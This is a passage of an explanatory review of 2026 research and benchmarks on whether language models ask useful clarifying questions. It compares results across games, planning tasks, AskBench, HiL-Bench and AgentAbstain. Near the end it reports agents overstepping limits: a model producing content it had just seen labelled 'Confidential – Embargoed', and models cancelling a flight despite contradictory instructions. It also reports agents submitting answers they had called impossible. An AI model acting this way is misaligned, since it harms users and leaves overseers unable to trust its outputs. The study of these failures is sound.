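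The scores from games in which the program chose every shot allow a fairer comparison of the three models' own questions, because the program used the answers in the same way for all three Captains. The program that never asks questions scored 0.614. GPT-5's eight questions per game added 0.094 to that score, GPT-4o's twelve added 0.113, and Llama-4-Scout's fourteen added 0.071. On average, each of GPT-5's questions added more than twice as much as each of Llama-4-Scout's. Part of that difference may arise because the first few questions in a game usually add more than later ones, and GPT-5 asked fewer.

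This supports the idea that stronger models ask better questions, but it provides little evidence about the role of knowledge. GPT-5 also differs from the other two models in reasoning and training, and knowing more about the world helps little in Battleship. The rules specify the ships, the game places them at random, and the program supplies the possible boards and their probabilities. Grand and colleagues point out that people can write such a program by hand for Battleship, but that an agent in a less clearly defined setting would have to learn one. For example, nobody has a program that lists what users might mean by "clean up my desktop".

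GPT-5, the strongest model, asked only about half as many questions as the others. It left about seven unused in each game, even though questions didn't count against the score. This may have lowered its score. When the program chose both questions and shots but each model still decided when to ask, GPT-5 asked the fewest questions and scored lowest of the three (0.722), although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Asking fewer questions seems to fit the third view, but GPT-5 can't have been relying on the defaults that view describes, because the ships have no usual place.

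### Faces and cities

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with Guess Who?, in which the player identifies one of 100 characters from features such as hair color, glasses and hats. The model saw the full list of characters, asked eight yes/no questions and then had one guess. Seven questions would be enough if each one halved the set and every answer was correct.

| Characters identified | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
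|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30% | 62% |
| Program chooses questions | 45% | 73% |
| Program chooses the guess | 55% | 67% |
| Program chooses both | 72% | 90% |

Here, better questions alone raised success by 15 and 11 percentage points. Choosing the guess helped Llama-4-Scout more than choosing the questions did, while the reverse was true for GPT-4o. The results probably differ from Battleship partly because a model can check 100 written descriptions against eight answers more easily than it can work out all the ways to arrange ships on a grid. The stronger model again asked more informative questions when it played alone (an average of 0.45 bits, against 0.41), but this gap was much smaller than the gap in success.

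*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) comes closer to separating reasoning from knowledge. Players had up to 30 yes/no questions to find one of the world's 40 most populous cities, which the researchers chose because even a small model would know about them. In some games, the player could see which cities were still possible after each answer, while in others it saw only the conversation. The same Qwen3-8B model can answer with or without reasoning first, but the two versions of Qwen3-30B were trained separately.

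| Games won (average questions) | List hidden, no reasoning | List hidden, reasoning | List shown, no reasoning | List shown, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8% (29.6) | 94% (15.8) | 77% (16.0) | 100% (8.9) |
| Qwen3-30B | 10% (29.1) | 93% (14.9) | 100% (8.0) | 100% (7.1) |

With the list hidden, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's share of games won from 8% to 94% without adding any facts. Its questions improved less than its win rate. Finding one of 40 cities takes 5.32 bits of information, and the model gained an average of 4.95 bits per game without reasoning. Its questions usually ruled out all but one or two cities, but it failed to name the right one and kept asking. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of the same size, won 81% of its games with the list hidden, even without reasoning.

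Showing the list helped almost as much as reasoning did. This fits the view that knowledge improves questions by supplying possibilities, but the list also shrank after each answer, so the model didn't have to keep track of what it had learned. When the models reasoned with the list hidden, the larger one did no better than the smaller one, which would be expected if both already knew all 40 cities well.

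### Results from 2026

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models at 20 questions, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Models that asked more informative questions generally found the target more often, but some models whose questions were about equally informative differed considerably in how often they succeeded. When the researchers gave different models the same finished conversations and asked for the answer, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2023, stronger models identified the target more often. Most models narrowed the field well at first and then struggled to separate the last few similar candidates. To check the measure against human judgment, the researchers also had people choose the better of two questions, and their choices agreed with the calculated information gain in 76.5% of 200 pairs.

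Calculation still beats a model's own judgment in some of these games. In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) consider an opponent who picks the item that will take longest to find, so knowing which items are common doesn't help the asker. They prove that halving the set each time is the best strategy even against this opponent, if the asker may ask any yes/no question and the number of items is a power of two. With a limited choice of questions, the asker may also need to be unpredictable. In one of their examples, there are three items and three available questions, each of which singles out a different item. If the asker always starts with the same question, the opponent can choose an item that takes two questions to find. If the asker picks the first question at random, it needs 1.67 questions on average. In every setting they tested, their program, which plans several questions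 ahead for such an opponent, did better in the worst case than prompting the model directly.

The most recent comparison, *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026), tested six models from different companies. Each model received between 4 and 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and had to find the one that a second copy of the same model had been shown. It was allowed exactly as many yes/no questions as it would need if each answer halved the remaining paragraphs, such as ten for 1,024 paragraphs. Each model played 68 games. Potash estimated how informative the first question was from how often the answer was "yes".

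| | Games won | Information in first question (bits) | Questions about letters in the title (sets of 64 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82% | 1.00 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81% | 0.98 | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75% | 0.93 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 1.00 | 26% |
| GLM-5.3 | 66% | 0.99 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0.76 | 0% |

Claude Opus 5 finished last, although it is at or near the top of rankings of general ability. The cause was mostly bad answers, so the result is not strong evidence that asking is a separate skill. In 32 of its 40 losses, the copy that saw the paragraph gave a wrong answer, nearly always a "no" that should have been a "yes". In seven games, it denied that a person was "an individual human being". These errors also lower the estimate for the first question, because they make an even split look uneven. In the games that it didn't lose to a wrong answer, Opus 5's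 questions failed to separate the target from another paragraph 19% of the time, compared with 17% for the other five models together.

Potash reports a correlation of 0.88 between how informative a model's first question is and the share of games it wins, but this depends entirely on Opus 5. Among the other five models, the correlation is close to zero. Their first questions were all nearly as informative as possible, so this measure can barely distinguish them.

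Unlike the weaker Captains in Battleship, these models rarely misused what they had learned. Only about 3% of losses came from naming a paragraph that the answers had ruled out. The five better models' losses more often came from questions that left two or more paragraphs that fit every answer. This was about as likely at each step with 1,024 paragraphs as with 16, but longer games had more steps at which it could happen. The five models together won 95% of games with four paragraphs and 55% of those with 1,024.

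In larger sets, the two models with the most informative first questions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, sometimes asked whether the title began with a letter in a certain range. This method needs almost no knowledge of the subjects. A model can split the set evenly just by counting titles, whereas it is hard to find a topic that covers exactly half of 1,024 paragraphs. The method works because every possibility is already listed and named, so it wouldn't help an agent find out what a user wants done with a messy desktop.

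## Do stronger models ask about what matters to the user?

In the game 20 Questions, any question that divides the remaining possibilities is useful. When an agent works for a user, though, much of what it could find out makes no difference to the task. With world knowledge, a delivery agent may know to ask about drivers' return times, but it also has to work out which driver's return time would change today's routes. If knowledge helps with this, stronger models should find more of the facts that matter and ask fewer questions about the rest.

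### Hidden facts and their twins

Tang and colleagues built Ask2Decide, the benchmark that includes the candy-blending task, to test whether models can tell these facts apart. Its 43 planning tasks include routing vehicles, rostering nurses and scheduling work on machines. Each task involves an agent, an operator and a judge. The agent receives a short request and a set of records, and it can ask questions and run an optimization program. The operator, a person or a language model, has facts that are missing from the records or recorded incorrectly. The judge is a program that scores the agent's plans against the true facts.

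The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. It can send at most 15 messages. The agent knows that its first plan counts, so it has a reason to ask before planning. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

The judge gives each plan a loss between 0 and 1. The best possible plan has a loss of 0. A plan that breaks any of the true constraints is unworkable and has a loss of 1. Any other plan has a loss equal to the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, so a route 20% longer than necessary has a loss of 0.2.

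To measure how much a hidden fact matters, the researchers calculate its regret, the loss that an agent still risks under its safest plan without knowing the fact:

Δ = minₓ max{ ℓ(x; without the fact), ℓ(x; with the fact) }

Here x is a plan and ℓ is its loss. The formula takes the worse of each plan's two losses, then selects the plan where this value is smallest. If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero and asking about the fact cannot improve the decision.

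In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. According to the records, vehicle 1 can stay out until 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, this fact has a regret of 0.353. The safest plan brings vehicle 1 back by 10:00, which makes the routes 35.3% longer than necessary if the vehicle could have stayed out until 11:40. An agent that trusts the records does worse, because the shortest routes the records allow bring vehicle 1 back after 10:00.

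Vehicle 2 also has a 10:40 deadline that is missing from the records. But the same plan is best with or without this deadline, so its regret is zero. Tang and colleagues call a fact like this a twin. A twin has the same form as a fact that matters and sounds just as important, but it concerns a different object and doesn't change the best plan.

A fact's regret also depends on what else the agent knows. Once the agent knows all the other hidden facts, the regret of the 10:00 deadline falls to 0.007, while that of a 25-minute limit on rides rises from zero on its own to 0.141. An agent can use general knowledge of transport to come up with questions about return times and ride limits, but to rank them it has to calculate how each possible answer would affect this morning's routes.

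Even an ideal planner would sometimes ask about a twin. Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't affect the plan, but a much earlier one might have, and the agent can't know the time before it asks. Twins are still a useful control because an agent that works out where its plan is vulnerable should learn fewer twins than facts that matter.

### What four models found out

Tang and colleagues tested four models from 2026, with a language model as the operator. They also ran each task in a full-information condition.

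| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with full information | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Loss of first plan when the agent must ask | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Asking gap | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Unworkable first plans | 58% | 79% | 81% | 98% |
| Questions per task | 8.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Relevant facts uncovered before first plan | 52% | 39% | 43% | 3% |
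| Twins uncovered before first plan | 41% | 32% | 38% | 0% |
| Loss of final plan | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but when it had to ask for them, more than half of its first plans were unworkable. It still did best of the four models and uncovered more of the relevant facts than any other. Much of that lead seems to come from asking more questions. It asked about twice as many as Gemini 3.8 Flash and uncovered a third more of the relevant facts, but also over a quarter more of the twins.

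If a model's questions didn't depend on its plan, it would uncover relevant facts and twins equally often. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered relevant facts 5 to 11 percentage points more often than twins. Excluding facts that the operator volunteered gives almost the same difference (5 to 12 points). These figures are imprecise because there were only 43 tasks. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% intervals are 42% to 63% for relevant facts and 30% to 53% for twins.

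On 17 large tasks, with many named flights, vessels or clients, even this slight preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. On the eight easiest tasks, where the agent only has to pick from six or seven listed plans, it asked 3.3 questions and its first plan had a loss of just 0.18. Large tasks contain many more objects to ask about and make it harder to see which ones affect the plan, but they don't require knowledge of more obscure kinds of facts. The result therefore fits the view that asking well is a skill separate from knowledge, and that here it depends on calculation.

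The agents could have used their optimization program to test which changes in the records would disrupt their plans. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions this way, much as a program ranked the questions in Battleship. They did not build such an agent, so it is unclear how many of the relevant facts a very good questioner could find within 15 messages.

### Reading the asking gap

The asking gap is the loss of the first plan minus the loss with full information. By this measure, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looks slightly better at asking than GPT-6.1 Sol (a gap of 0.56 against 0.57), even though its first plans were much worse. This is because DeepSeek's loss is 0.26 even with all the facts. Loss cannot exceed 1, so when a model plans poorly with full information, its loss has less room to rise when information is missing.

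Comparing asking gaps is even more misleading on the large tasks. DeepSeek's first plans all had a loss of 1, but its loss with full information was 0.59, so its asking gap was 0.41. GPT-6.1 Sol's loss rose from 0.07 with full information to 0.88, a gap of 0.81. DeepSeek uncovered only 26% of the relevant facts, yet its smaller gap makes it look twice as good at asking. A small asking gap indicates good questions only if the loss with full information is also small.

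The final plan is not a good measure of how well an agent asks questions either, because the agent also learns from a rejection that the plan is wrong, and often which part. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, but its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections. The other three models' losses started between 0.60 and 0.82 and ended between 0.42 and 0.45.

### Simulated users and real ones

How easily an agent recovers from a wrong plan also depends on whether a person or a language model answers it. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After a wrong plan, people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. The default simulator, a language model with an ordinary prompt, left it out in 7%.

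The default simulator made the agent look worse at asking, because 49% of first plans were unworkable with it, compared with 33% with people. It also made the agent look slightly better at recovering, because 6% of plans were unworkable after revisions, compared with 8% with people.

For the main results, the researchers therefore built a simulated operator that imitates the human sessions. A program first picks the operator's reaction, such as rejecting a plan without explanation, at the rates they observed in people. A language model then selects the facts to reveal, and a second call to the model writes a reply about as long as a person's. This operator left out the correcting fact in 48% of cases. Final plans made with it were also about as good as those made with people, but the researchers did not report this comparison for first plans, which determine the benchmark's main score. In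 a separate test on 24 tasks, 16 first plans were unworkable with this operator and 14 with the default one. GPT-6.1 Sol might therefore have done better than 58% suggests if people had answered its questions. The simulator can't be the cause of most of the failures, though, since only one or two of the 24 first plans failed when the operator stated every fact at the start.

Simulated users differ from people in other benchmarks too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of customer across 165 airline and retail tasks. The models were more cooperative, gave complete information earlier and showed less real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with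 people. A simulator that gives information unprompted also makes asking less necessary, which can hide the difference between agents that ask good questions and those that don't.

Using a stronger model as the simulator does not reliably solve this problem. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator in Zhou and colleagues' study scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models scored higher among OpenAI's GPT models, but not reliably among others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with tests using people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, tests using simulators underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and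 overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use software tools and consult a simulated user, gives a more favorable picture. Its researchers reviewed 312 simulated replies and judged only four to be incorrect. One agent's score stayed between 39.2 and 44.5 when either of two other OpenAI models simulated the user. But the reviewers judged whether a person would respond similarly and did not compare the replies with real users' replies, so even the correct ones could contain more than a busy person would write.

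A simulated user can also give away the answer. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) had models infer a person's goals in planning problems such as stacking blocks. The models saw the plan the person expected and some of the goals, and could then question a simulated user, a DeepSeek model that had been given all the goals. The table shows how often the models named every hidden goal and no wrong ones.

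| | Without asking | After asking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, stacking blocks | 18% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, stacking blocks | 27% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-26B, satellites | 8% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, planetary rovers | 56% | 52% |

Qwen was better at inferring goals without help, but Gemma, the weaker model, gained much more from asking about the blocks. Gemma's larger gain is weak evidence that it asked better questions, because the simulated user commonly listed every goal outright. Qwen asked directly what the goals were in less than a fifth of its questions, and mostly asked about parts of the plan that didn't fit the goals. It may have gained less simply because its questions were less likely to prompt the simulated user to list them all. The simulated user also sometimes mixed false statements into its answers, which may have contributed to the poor results in other problems.

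### Right answers without the missing facts

A model can also answer correctly without learning what the user left out. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) measure separately whether a model answers correctly and whether it learns the missing details. Their benchmark, AskBench, starts from existing test questions in mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning. In one half, a language model removes details that should determine the answer. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes one about a patient with chest pain. Each question comes with a list of its missing points. The tested model has three turns and must use the last to answer. Coverage is the share of questions for which it obtained every missing point before answering.

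In the other half, the details are all there, but the user confidently states something false. For example, a user claims that metformin, a diabetes drug, works mainly by stimulating the release of insulin. Here, coverage is the share of questions in which the model corrected every false claim. Each half has 400 questions.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, trained to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
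| Missing details: correct answers | 56.7% | 49.5% | 33.2% | 61.5% |
| Missing details: coverage | 12.4% | 11.8% | 21.4% | 67.9% |
| False claims: correct answers | 84.0% | 73.0% | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| False claims: coverage | 74.9% | 60.2% | 18.8% | 64.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, both now well behind the best models, gave many more correct answers than the untrained Qwen model but obtained the missing details less often. Gemini must have answered at least 44% of the questions correctly without having all the details. It may not have needed them all, and it may have recognized some questions from a public test. But the result fits the idea that knowledge leads models to assume instead of ask, and in this test the assumptions were often right.

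The order reversed for false claims, where the stronger models had far higher coverage. A model needs world knowledge to catch a false claim. One that knows how metformin works can spot the error by itself, but it can't work out the patient's age from medical knowledge.

A stricter version of the test required the first message to contain only questions. Coverage of missing details was 22% for Gemini, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 13% for the untrained Qwen model, even though the general-purpose models often broke the rule and answered immediately. This suggests that the stronger models were no worse at identifying missing details. The low coverage in the ordinary version may come more from a tendency not to ask than from poor questions.

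Zhao and colleagues trained the Qwen model with rewards for asking about missing points and for answering correctly, and penalties for answering too early. This more than tripled its coverage of missing details. The higher accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model had evidently become better at answering as well as asking. Its score on complete medical questions also rose after training, from 65.3% to 93.6%.

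### Comparing sizes of the same model

Models from different companies differ in training as well as knowledge. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by testing three sizes of one model family, Qwen3, on AskBench. They tested each size before and after training it with their method, also called CLEAT. Size is a reasonable stand-in for knowledge, since Li found in tests with obscure facts that it accounts for most of the variation in how many facts a model knows.

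| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details: correct answers, untrained | 31.9% | 38.7% | 45.2% |
| Missing details: correct answers, trained | 36.9% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| Missing details: coverage, untrained | 24.5% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Missing details: coverage, trained | 27.6% | 34.9% | 31.7% |
| False claims: coverage, untrained | 27.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% |
| False claims: coverage, trained | 36.2% | 51.5% | 59.8% |

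Larger models gave more correct answers with or without the training, but before training they were hardly better at obtaining missing details. After training, coverage peaked at 4B and was about three points lower at 8B. Because the averages come from only three runs at each size, the drop is weak evidence that the largest model asked worse questions, but better evidence that coverage need not keep rising with accuracy. Among untrained models, coverage of false claims nearly doubled from the smallest to the largest, which again suggests that knowledge helps a model find errors about the world more than it helps it learn what only the user knows.

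CLEAT trains a model to ask when the answer would improve its work. The model continues a conversation several times from the same point, with the same hidden user goal. In some continuations it first gets the answer to a particular question, and in others it proceeds as it normally would. The average difference in results between the two groups is the value of that question to that model.

This value differs from decision value, which assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of the answer. Suppose a model has to predict a coin flip and can ask for the result. The answer raises the model's chance of being right from 50% to 100% if the model follows it, but makes no difference if the model ignores it. Greater ability may raise a question's value, because a stronger model can make better use of the answer, or lower it, because the model can manage well enough without the answer.

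Huang and colleagues also tested training that favors questions with high information gain instead. They used each measure only to choose which questions the 4B model tried, and in both cases rewarded the model for its results on the task. On airline customer-service tasks, the model succeeded 35.0% of the time when training favored questions that improved the outcome, 26.7% with no preference, and 23.3% when training favored informative questions. The researchers suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task itself. Favoring informative questions was better than having no preference in four of the six settings, but it was never as good as favoring questions that improved the outcome.

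### What is missing from a bug report

In software tasks, researchers can estimate how much a type of information matters by removing it and seeing whether the agent still succeeds. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took reports of real problems in open-source software and removed one to three types of information from each. An agent solved 43.8% of the problems with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

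They then estimated how much each type of information contributed to success, using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over different combinations of the other factors. Error information, such as an error message or a list of the function calls that led to a crash, had the highest value (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the solution (0.098) and a description of the expected behavior (0.057). The confidence intervals overlap, so this ranking is tentative. Error messages probably help because they can point the agent to the faulty file. They also argue that the information that matters most isn't what people most often omit. But the paper's table and text swap the figures for error information and expected behavior (65% and 33%), so that claim is in doubt.

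A useful question must also be one the user can answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the incomplete one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, such as a stack trace. Unanswerable ones often concerned the inner workings of the program, such as the order in which its components run. Technical knowledge can lead a model to ask such questions. When a user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF, for example, GPT-5 asked for the intermediate typesetting file and asked whether the spaces in it were explicit or came from the typesetting program's automatic spacing.

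To compare the questions themselves, the researchers had the same agent do the programming each time and changed only the model that asked.

| | No questions | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 | Trained 8B model | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 22.4% | 29.6% | 35.6% | 36.8% | 41.6% |
| Questions per problem | 0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.0 | – |
| Answerable questions | – | 33.9% | 36.9% | 37.3% | – |
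| Relevance score | – | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0.622 | – |
| Questions about error information | – | 6.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% | – |

GPT-5's questions helped the agent solve more problems than the smaller GPT-5 nano's did, as expected if knowledge improves questions. But they were no more relevant by the researchers' measure, which weights each question by the estimated value of the type of information it requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute GPT-5's advantage to its higher share of answerable questions, though the difference is small, at about 1.9 answerable questions per problem compared with 1.8. GPT-5 may also have asked for more useful details within each type, which these measures would miss. With 250 problems, some of its advantage could be due to chance.

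Both GPT-5 models surely know that error messages help programmers find faults, yet they asked few questions about them. The trained 8B model asked about errors far more often because its training rewarded it for requesting the most valuable types of information. When it was trained without that reward, 32.0% of problems were solved with the help of its questions. Without the reward for answerable questions, 24.4% were solved, barely more than when no questions were asked.

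The simulated user in this experiment could only repeat what was in the full report. A real user might be able to run a command and send back the result, so some questions the researchers counted as unanswerable might get useful answers in practice. The trained model was also less reliable than GPT-5 at connecting the symptoms in a report to their possible causes when noticing a gap required a deep understanding of the code. Its overall results don't show this weakness.

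## Do agents notice what is missing and choose to ask?

An agent that doesn't ask for missing information may have overlooked the gap, or it may have noticed the gap and gone ahead anyway, like the models that labeled a question ambiguous but still answered it. World knowledge could help an agent notice what is missing, since the agent would know what a complete request contains, but it would do little to make the agent ask.

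### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested agents on 300 tasks with missing information. Half involve programming in real software projects, and half involve writing a database query. Annotators took the tasks from existing benchmarks and added three to five gaps to each. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary fact is missing, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguities, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern California ones.

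Most gaps appear only after the agent has started working. A request to filter by overall rating looks clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven columns with similar names. The agent can ask about a gap at any time and is instructed to ask when it can't find the information itself. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them, or "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. A general request for more details gets no answer, and a question about several gaps gets an answer to only one.

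The researchers score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of questions that target a gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it had found the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

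In the table, an agent has solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: solved with full information | 86.0% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| Database: solved when the agent must ask | 5.3% | 17.3% | 35.3% | 39.3% |
| Database: recall | 14.0% | 22.7% | 59.2% | 61.2% |
| Database: precision | 55.3% | 54.3% | 35.6% | 54.3% |
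| Database: Ask-F1 | 22.3% | 32.1% | 44.5% | 57.5% |
| Software: solved with full information | 67.3% | 67.3% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| Software: solved when the agent must ask | 2.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| Software: recall | 23.5% | 27.0% | 36.2% | 34.6% |
| Software: precision | 56.5% | 52.3% | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Software: Ask-F1 | 33.2% | 35.6% | 41.1% | 29.9% |

All four models did far worse when they had to ask. The drop is so large partly because overlooking one gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap will find all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time, and will do so in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to the 39.3% of database tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, so recall is a better measure of how much a model notices than the number of tasks it solves.

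Ask-F1 is also a poor predictor of which model will solve the most tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 on the software tasks but solved the most of them. Its many irrelevant questions lowered its score and would have annoyed a real user, but they didn't prevent it from finishing the work.

To test whether agents have to discover the gaps, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without the tools for inspecting the database, running queries and looking up business rules. It could still ask questions, but its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall of contradictions fell the least, because these are often visible in the request itself. Opus 4.6 surely knows that "quick" needs a time limit, but a company's records might well define one, so the agent can't be sure the limit is missing until it has looked. Knowledge of the particular database therefore seems to matter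 more here than knowledge of databases in general.

### Overlooked gaps and ignored ones

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. They describe a different pattern for each company's models:

- OpenAI's models acted confidently on wrong beliefs, and being able to ask changed little. In one run, the documentation stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway as a measure of stable economic conditions.
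- Claude Opus 4.6 often detected a problem without resolving it. It explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as other models, and sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad questions about the databases, at an average of 6.6 per task. When it could ask, its failed runs less often ended without a query and more often contained a wrong one.

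The second pattern is the clearest example of noticing a gap and proceeding, but it was not common. The researchers found it in 45% of one class of Claude's failures, which contains only 20 runs. Across all four models, when they could ask about the database tasks, the agent submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that it was wrong in about 7% of the classified failures (37 of 551). Reasoning from wrong beliefs accounted for about 45%. These figures suggest that agents overlook gaps more often than they ignore them, although the classification can't detect doubts that a model doesn't write down.

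Other experiments suggest that agents often have the evidence they need. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or a tool that fails, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%.

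In some tasks, the reason to stop appears only during the work. When agents failed to stop in these tasks, the reason had already appeared in a tool's output 74% of the time. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A fact can appear in a tool's output without the model understanding its importance, but in some cases the model clearly noticed the fact. For example, GPT-5.4 repeated a label that read "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content.

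*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes both kinds of failure in a more extreme test that replaced the task description with a meaningless placeholder. In some responses, agents acknowledged that the task was missing but still proceeded, while in others they proceeded without mentioning it.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents solvable tasks and then blocked them, for instance by making the source folder read-only. In 98.6% of runs where only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agent collected enough evidence to establish this, according to the researchers' rules. Even so, agents continued until they had used up their 80 steps in 34.0% of the runs. Giving them a tool for requesting help, with instructions on when to use it, reduced that share to 6.7%. Many of these agents could evidently act on the evidence once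 requesting help was an explicit option. But an error message is easier to recognize than an unstated preference, so the share of ignored gaps is probably lower when the missing information is about what the user wants.

### Judgment or capability

Trinh and colleagues conclude that judgment, not capability, limits these agents. Their task selection supports part of this conclusion. They kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model could usually solve it when given all the answers. The failures therefore show that the agents lacked information they could have requested.

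But this selection also determines much of the result. The researchers rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as retrying three times, so they excluded the cases where a knowledgeable agent can safely assume instead of asking. The benchmark therefore can't show how often silent assumptions go wrong in ordinary work, and the drop from full information would be smaller on tasks where guessing sometimes succeeds.

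It is also unclear whether judgment is separate from capability. In the full-information condition, the agent receives the missing facts and doesn't have to notice they are missing. Finding a gap deep in unfamiliar code may take much of the same ability as programming. If so, newer models should be better at it. GPT-5.5 found 55% of the gaps in the software tasks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.4, and solved 32% of the tasks, compared with 1%. Its precision was lower (43% against 52%), so the improvement came from asking about more of the gaps.

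Scale Labs' ranking of models on its own benchmark, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, shows further progress by December 2026. Muse Wonder 1.0 solved 80% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 solved 77%, while GPT-5.4 solved 10%. The test conditions may have changed, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved 38% in this ranking but 24% in the paper. The improvement within the ranking is still large. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so companies could also have trained their newer models on them or on similar ones.

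The ranking doesn't simply follow general ability. GPT-6 Astra solved 65% of the tasks and GPT-6.1 Terra solved 68%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (61%) did about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 (59%). In October 2026, Scale Labs reported that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark from which HiL-Bench takes its software tasks. The same model solved 57% of the tasks in HiL-Bench. The two tests used different programs to run the model, and half of HiL-Bench's tasks are database tasks, but weak programming ability is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

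Liu and colleagues' pairs allow a more direct comparison. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the versions they should carry out and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. A model that succeeded at one version of a pair was no more likely to succeed at the other (the average correlation was −0.10). Open-weight and closed models were about equally good at the tasks they should carry out, but closed models were better at recognizing when to stop (62.4% against 53.1%). Success at a task therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will recognize a version it shouldn't attempt. The benchmark accepts a refusal as well as a question, so it is weaker evidence of whether models would ask a useful question.

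### How instructions change the asking rate

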